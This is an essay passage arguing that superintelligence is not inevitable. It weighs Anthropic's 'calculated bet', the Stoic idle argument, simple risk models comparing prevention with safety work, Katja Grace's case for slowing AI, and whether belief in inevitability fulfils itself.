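People who expect nobody to stop superintelligence often conclude that careful people should build it first, or that anyone worried about it should work only on making it safe. In Borretti's account, an AI executive who believes it is inevitable concludes that the company must build it first and get it right, while a national security official concludes that the United States must beat China. A safety researcher looks for a way to make superintelligence turn out well, and may never ask what to do if there isn't one. Borretti thinks the researcher is probably being rational if superintelligence is inevitable, because it makes sense to keep working on a seemingly impossible problem when the only alternative is certain death. But if it is not inevitable, people could also choose not to build it.

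### Anthropic's bet

*Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its AI to behave, calls the company's position "a calculated bet". Anthropic thinks AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, but builds it anyway. It reasons that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", safety-focused developers should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to developers who care less about safety.

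The bet makes sense even if "regardless" means only "regardless of what Anthropic does." Several developers are close behind, so the company could quit and change fairly little, even if a law binding every developer would change a lot.

Anthropic argues in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that safety research requires frontier models, because the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how well each method works as models grow. If large models are very dangerous, researchers will also need them to produce convincing evidence of the danger. These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to frontier models, but weaker reasons to own a company that trains them, since outsiders can get access too. METR's evaluators, for example, now study Anthropic's models from inside the company,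 though outsiders can study only what the owner lets them see.

Amodei adds an argument about influence, which he calls the "Race to the Top". By this he means adopting responsible practices that rivals then feel pressure to copy, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Customers and journalists sometimes create similar pressure. If this works, Anthropic makes its rivals' models safer as well as its own.

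Most of the evidence for this is Amodei's own account, but one good example is public. In September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. Sam Altman then promised it too, and the White House accord soon committed six companies to outside audits. Because the government had a part in the accord, it is hard to say how much of this was due to competition between companies.

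The obvious objection is that a leading company speeds up the whole field, however careful it is. Rivals copy its methods and rush to match its products, and its success attracts investors. Amodei accepts much of this. He writes that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He also writes that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly.

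In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the 2023 essay, Matuschak objects that the company never discusses incentives. Its founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, so a claim that they would resist needed much more support. Later events partly support this objection. In 2022 Anthropic used the first version of Claude for safety research instead of releasing it. By November 2026 it was selling a model that, in its own comparison, did about twice as well as any rival's on paid freelance work. Zvi quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who says that organizations end up hastening AI's arrival whatever their original goal. Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission, and its decision to postpone a major training run is some evidence of that.

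Every developer can also make the same argument. OpenAI's founders wanted to ensure that AI would benefit humanity, and former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic as a safer alternative. If five companies each believe they are the most careful, all five will race, even though at least four of them will be wrong.

Anthropic's original plan did not treat superintelligence as strictly inevitable. The 2023 essay considers a "pessimistic" scenario in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe. In that case, Anthropic would gather evidence of the danger and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building such systems. If safety turned out to be extremely hard but not impossible, the plan might include halting AI progress while researchers worked on safety. Amodei now calls a pause infeasible, although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that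 nobody could build AI safely. If a pause is infeasible, Anthropic's worst-case plan would probably fail because institutions could not act on the alarm. Even Anthropic therefore has a strong reason to want a halt to become feasible.

### The idle argument

The philosophers of ancient Greece and Rome discussed a more extreme reason for doing nothing. Cicero describes it in On Fate, which the website Logic Museum reproduces in Latin and English. They called it the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. It concerns a person who is ill:

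1. Either you are fated to recover, or you are fated not to.
2. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, believed in fate but rejected this argument. He distinguished simple facts, which hold whatever anyone does, from complex ones, which depend on something else happening too. If Laius is fated to have a son, it makes no sense to add "whether or not he sleeps with a woman". If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he is also fated to have an opponent. Likewise, you may be fated to recover because you are fated to call a doctor. Steps 2 and 3 fail because "whether or not" does not follow from fate.

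Some philosophers, including the sceptic Carneades, thought this conceded too much. Carneades argued that if earlier causes settle everything, including the decision to call the doctor, then nothing is in our power. Since some things are, he concluded that not everything happens by fate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* discusses both replies. People who plan for AI don't have to choose between them, because both philosophers agree that effort isn't useless just because there is a fact about what will happen.

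Superintelligence is clearly a complex outcome in Chrysippus's sense, because people can build it only if investors pay for data centers and engineers train models. Even if it is already true that someone will build it in 2031, that may be true only because legislators will reject a ban in 2028. In that case, their votes matter as much as the doctor does.

Cicero's example of a simple fact is that Socrates will die on a certain day, whatever he does. O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, points out that this is a poor example, because when Socrates dies depends on what he does. A better example would be that Socrates will die eventually. Borretti thinks people similarly confuse "eventually" with a particular date when they call superintelligence inevitable.

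A careful defender of inevitability claims only that attempts at prevention would fail, and doesn't rely on the idle argument. This is like saying that a disease is incurable, which is sometimes true but requires evidence about the treatments. The defender likewise needs evidence about treaties, chip controls and politics, and the claim that superintelligence is coming doesn't provide it.

The idle argument would also imply that safety research is pointless. Either superintelligence will go well or it will not, so by the same reasoning there is no need to work on making it safe. Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion. People who say the arrival of superintelligence is settled usually think its safety depends on what researchers do, so they need a reason to treat its arrival and its safety differently.

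### Comparing prevention with safety

One possible reason is that safety work does more good. Let q be the chance that someone builds superintelligence and r the chance of catastrophe if they do. The overall chance of catastrophe is q × r, which is 27% if q is 0.9 and r is 0.3.

Now suppose that some amount of effort, such as a year's work by a hundred people, could either lower q by a or lower r by b. Prevention would cut the chance of catastrophe by a × r, and safety work would cut it by b × q. So prevention does more good when

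a × r > b × q

With these numbers, prevention reduces the risk more than safety work only if a is more than three times as large as b. Lowering q from 90% to 87% reduces the chance of catastrophe from 27% to 26.1%, and so does lowering r from 30% to 29%. Prevention needs the larger reduction because 70% of the superintelligences it might prevent would not have caused a catastrophe, whereas safety work is wasted only in the 10% of cases where nobody builds superintelligence.

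| Chance of catastrophe if built (r) | How many times larger than b must a be, if q is 0.9? |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 |

This helps explain why people who agree that superintelligence is likely can disagree so much about what to do. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, so he has good reason to focus on safety. For someone who puts r at 0.9, prevention needs to be only as effective as safety work. They probably also think safety research is extremely difficult, which makes b small and strengthens the case for prevention.

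Nobody has measured a or b, and both depend on who makes the effort. An engineer who understands neural networks may have much more effect on r, and a senator on q. The effects also shrink as more people do the same kind of work, so even if most of the effort should go to safety, some should go elsewhere.

In these terms, inevitability means that a is zero, which is a much stronger claim than saying q is 0.9. A high q may show only that few people have seriously tried to lower it. Prevention is never worthwhile if a is zero, but even a small positive a may justify it when the stakes are large enough.

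The calculation treats q and r as separate, but work on one can affect the other. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity. Spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the risk to humanity, because it could persuade such actors to go ahead. If safety work lowers r from 30% to 25% but reassures enough governments and investors to raise q from 70% to 90%, the chance of catastrophe rises from 21% to 22.5%. Trying to prevent superintelligence can also help safety, even if the attempt fails, because it may give researchers more time.

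### Benefits and delay

So far the calculation has counted only catastrophes. But preventing superintelligence also means giving up its benefits. Let V be how good a safe superintelligence would be, divided by how bad a catastrophe would be, both compared with never building it. Prevention avoids a catastrophe with probability r but gives up V with probability 1 − r. Safety work turns a catastrophe into a success, so it gains 1 + V. Prevention is now better when

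a × (r − (1 − r)V) > b × q × (1 + V)

With q at 0.9 and r at 0.3, a must be 3 times as large as b if V is 0, 4.3 times if V is 0.1, and 9 times if V is 0.25. If V is above about 0.43, permanently giving up superintelligence does more harm than good, however easy it is.

The right value of V depends on whose lives count. In Bostrom's simplest model, which counts only people alive now, V is 34 (1,360 years gained against 40 lost), so prevention makes sense only if r is above 97%. Someone who thinks human extinction would be far worse than the deaths of eight billion people will use a much smaller V, unless they also think humanity's best possible future requires superintelligence.

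Most proposals to stop superintelligence would only delay it, which would lose far less of its benefits than never building it. Suppose that r is 0.3, V is 0.25 and a delay loses a tenth of the benefits, perhaps because some people die before they can enjoy them. The delay is worthwhile if safety researchers use the time to lower r by just 1.4 percentage points. On the view in Bostrom (2003), which counts all future generations, a delay loses so little that almost any reduction in risk would justify it.

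Delay can also fail to help. Bostrom finds that people alive now should launch earlier if safety research is very slow, and also if it is very fast, because then they soon have little left to gain by waiting. Superintelligence might also protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered diseases. If those dangers carried a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, a ten-year delay would add about one percentage point of risk. That would cancel most of the benefit if the delay lowered r by only 1.4 points, but a much smaller share if the delay halved r.

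### Grace's case for slowing down

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that people worried about AI have applied a double standard. They spent more than a decade trying to design a perfectly good, godlike machine, but when somebody suggested persuading the world not to build a dangerous one, they called it hopeless because it would mean coordinating a great many people. Grace thinks that slowing AI, though not necessarily easy, isn't obviously harder than making superintelligence safe before anyone builds an unsafe one, and that it deserves the same ambition.

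She uses "slowing down" to mean anything from cutting funding to halting some kinds of research until they are safe. Researchers could refuse certain work, companies could agree on when to pause, and countries with similar interests could pass similar laws, all without a treaty or a world government. People everywhere avoid eating sand without any agreement, because they know it is bad for them. If AI were clearly deadly to whoever built it, spreading good information might be almost enough to slow development.

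The comparison works only if people agree about the danger, and they don't. Grace guessed that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI labs would achieve a decent slowdown. In September 2026 several of them publicly supported slowing down, but the delays that followed lasted only weeks. This suggests convincing leaders helps but doesn't remove the pressure from rivals and investors.

Grace also suspects that people treat any force above zero as if it were unlimited. They see no point in a delay that cannot last forever or a rule that would not stop every project. Economic pressure is often weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans a year. This is good evidence that valuable inventions can go undeveloped for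 years, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because nobody in the 1930s was spending hundreds of billions of dollars to develop penicillin before a rival did.

Even a short delay could be valuable. One extra year gives humanity eight billion person-years, and only a tiny share of them would need to go to useful work for the delay to be worthwhile. Relations between governments can improve in that time, and public opinion can change even faster, as it did at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in February 2020. Enough support for a second year of delay might therefore develop during the first.

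A common objection to slowing down is that it means losing the lead. Grace takes one version from the writer Scott Alexander, who pointed out that campaigns for caution would mostly slow the United States and its most careful companies. The future would then depend on developers who ignored the campaigns.

Grace answers that falling behind can be the better choice even when a rival is racing. In one of her examples, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival also has a 5% chance of spoiling an otherwise good future. You can race, with a 50% chance of winning, or put everything into safety and certainly lose, in which case half of your safety work benefits the rival.

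In a simplified version of her model, if you race, the chance of a disappointing future is 14% when you win and about 18% when the rival does, or 16% on average. If you work on safety instead, the rival's risk from unsafe AI falls from 14% to 7%. Adding the chance that the rival spoils things brings the total to about 12%, so you do better by working on safety than by racing, even though the rival wins. This holds as long as at least about a sixth of your safety work benefits the rival, so the result depends heavily on whether the rival would use it. The rival in this example is also only slightly worse than you, so someone who expects a dictatorship to create a terrible future will reach a different answer.

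Grace also disputes the word "we" in "we would lose". People tend to plan on behalf of the United States or the AI safety community, even though they can talk to people outside those groups. If the United States would slow down but is afraid of China, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

Another reply is that a pause could lead to a sudden jump. If governments banned large training runs for two years but allowed other research, and algorithms kept becoming six times as efficient each year, a developer could get 36 times as much from the same computers as soon as the ban ended. People would have less chance to learn from intermediate models, and one company might get far ahead. Governments could reduce the danger by restricting research as well, or by raising the limit on training gradually. But if the pause ended because somebody broke it, the jump would benefit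 whoever was least willing to follow the rules.

Some people also want to save any slowdown for later because, as Bostrom also argues, safety researchers could learn more from it then. Grace considers this plausible, along with the worry about jumps, but says each of these arguments could go either way. The argument for waiting has weakened since 2022, because today's models are advanced enough for researchers to study some of the dangerous behaviour they feared. Waiting also depends on people noticing the right moment and still being able to slow down then.

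### Does the belief fulfil itself?

Belief in inevitability could bring superintelligence about by discouraging people from trying to stop it. Imagine a bill to halt development that needs 51 votes out of 100. Sixty members favour it, but 15 of them won't anger the AI industry for a lost cause. The bill gets 60 votes if those 15 expect it to pass, and 45 if they expect it to fail. Either prediction comes true if enough members believe it, so a correct prediction of failure would not show that failure was inevitable.

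In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), O'Sullivan describes a "manufacture of inevitability". Investors fund AI because they think AGI is near, researchers join the companies where they expect the future to happen, and governments delay regulation to avoid handicapping their own leading companies. Other kinds of AI research then lose money and talent, which makes the prediction about AGI more likely to come true. O'Sullivan adds that technology leaders who call progress unstoppable mean that they themselves can't be stopped.

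The mechanism is plausible, but O'Sullivan shows only that it could work, and the same events have other explanations. Investors also fund AI companies because the models improve and customers pay for them. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, and a prophecy alone is unlikely to explain that growth. O'Sullivan also argues that experts have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades since the mid-twentieth century and keep postponing the date. This argument looks much weaker now, since AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the year since the essay appeared.

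The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, made a similar argument in 2025. It wrote that talk of AGI adds a "veneer of inevitability", because people assume that if one company doesn't build it, another will. This gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI that already exists. The institute also gives a counterexample to the idea that belief is enough to get a technology built. In the 1980s, fear that Japan would dominate AI helped persuade the US government to spend a billion dollars on its Strategic Computing Initiative, but the programme failed.

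Oldenburg and Papyshev report in *The Stories We Govern By* that Bareis and Katzenbach examined policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany in 2022 and found that all four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that describing AI this way can create a "lock-in" effect, in which governments make promises and investments that they then feel bound to justify.

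Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three texts, one each from people who fear extinction, people who want to accelerate AI, and critics of its present harms. They argue that all three groups describe AI's course as fixed, which leaves governments with fewer options to consider. Their own reading of the texts partly contradicts this. MIRI, from the first group, wants governments to halt or strictly regulate development, and the critics at the Distributed AI Research Institute think people can refuse harmful technology. Three texts are also too few to represent such large groups.

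These studies show what governments and campaigners write, but not whether this writing changes what anyone does. Grace cites a representative British survey in which people felt they had no control over AI's development. Some blamed the power of companies or governments, and others gave reasons that amounted to technological determinism. This is closer to the effect O'Sullivan describes, though people may feel powerless because they have little power. A better test would be to tell some people, chosen at random, that superintelligence is inevitable and others only that it is likely, and then measure how many in each group write to a legislator.

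Expecting superintelligence can also make people try to stop it. More than 100,000 people signed the 2025 call for a ban, and few would have signed if they had thought superintelligence was a fantasy. Amodei asked for a slowdown only once he thought dangerous models were close. So warning people that superintelligence is likely may reduce the chance that it gets built, as long as they think they can still do something about it.
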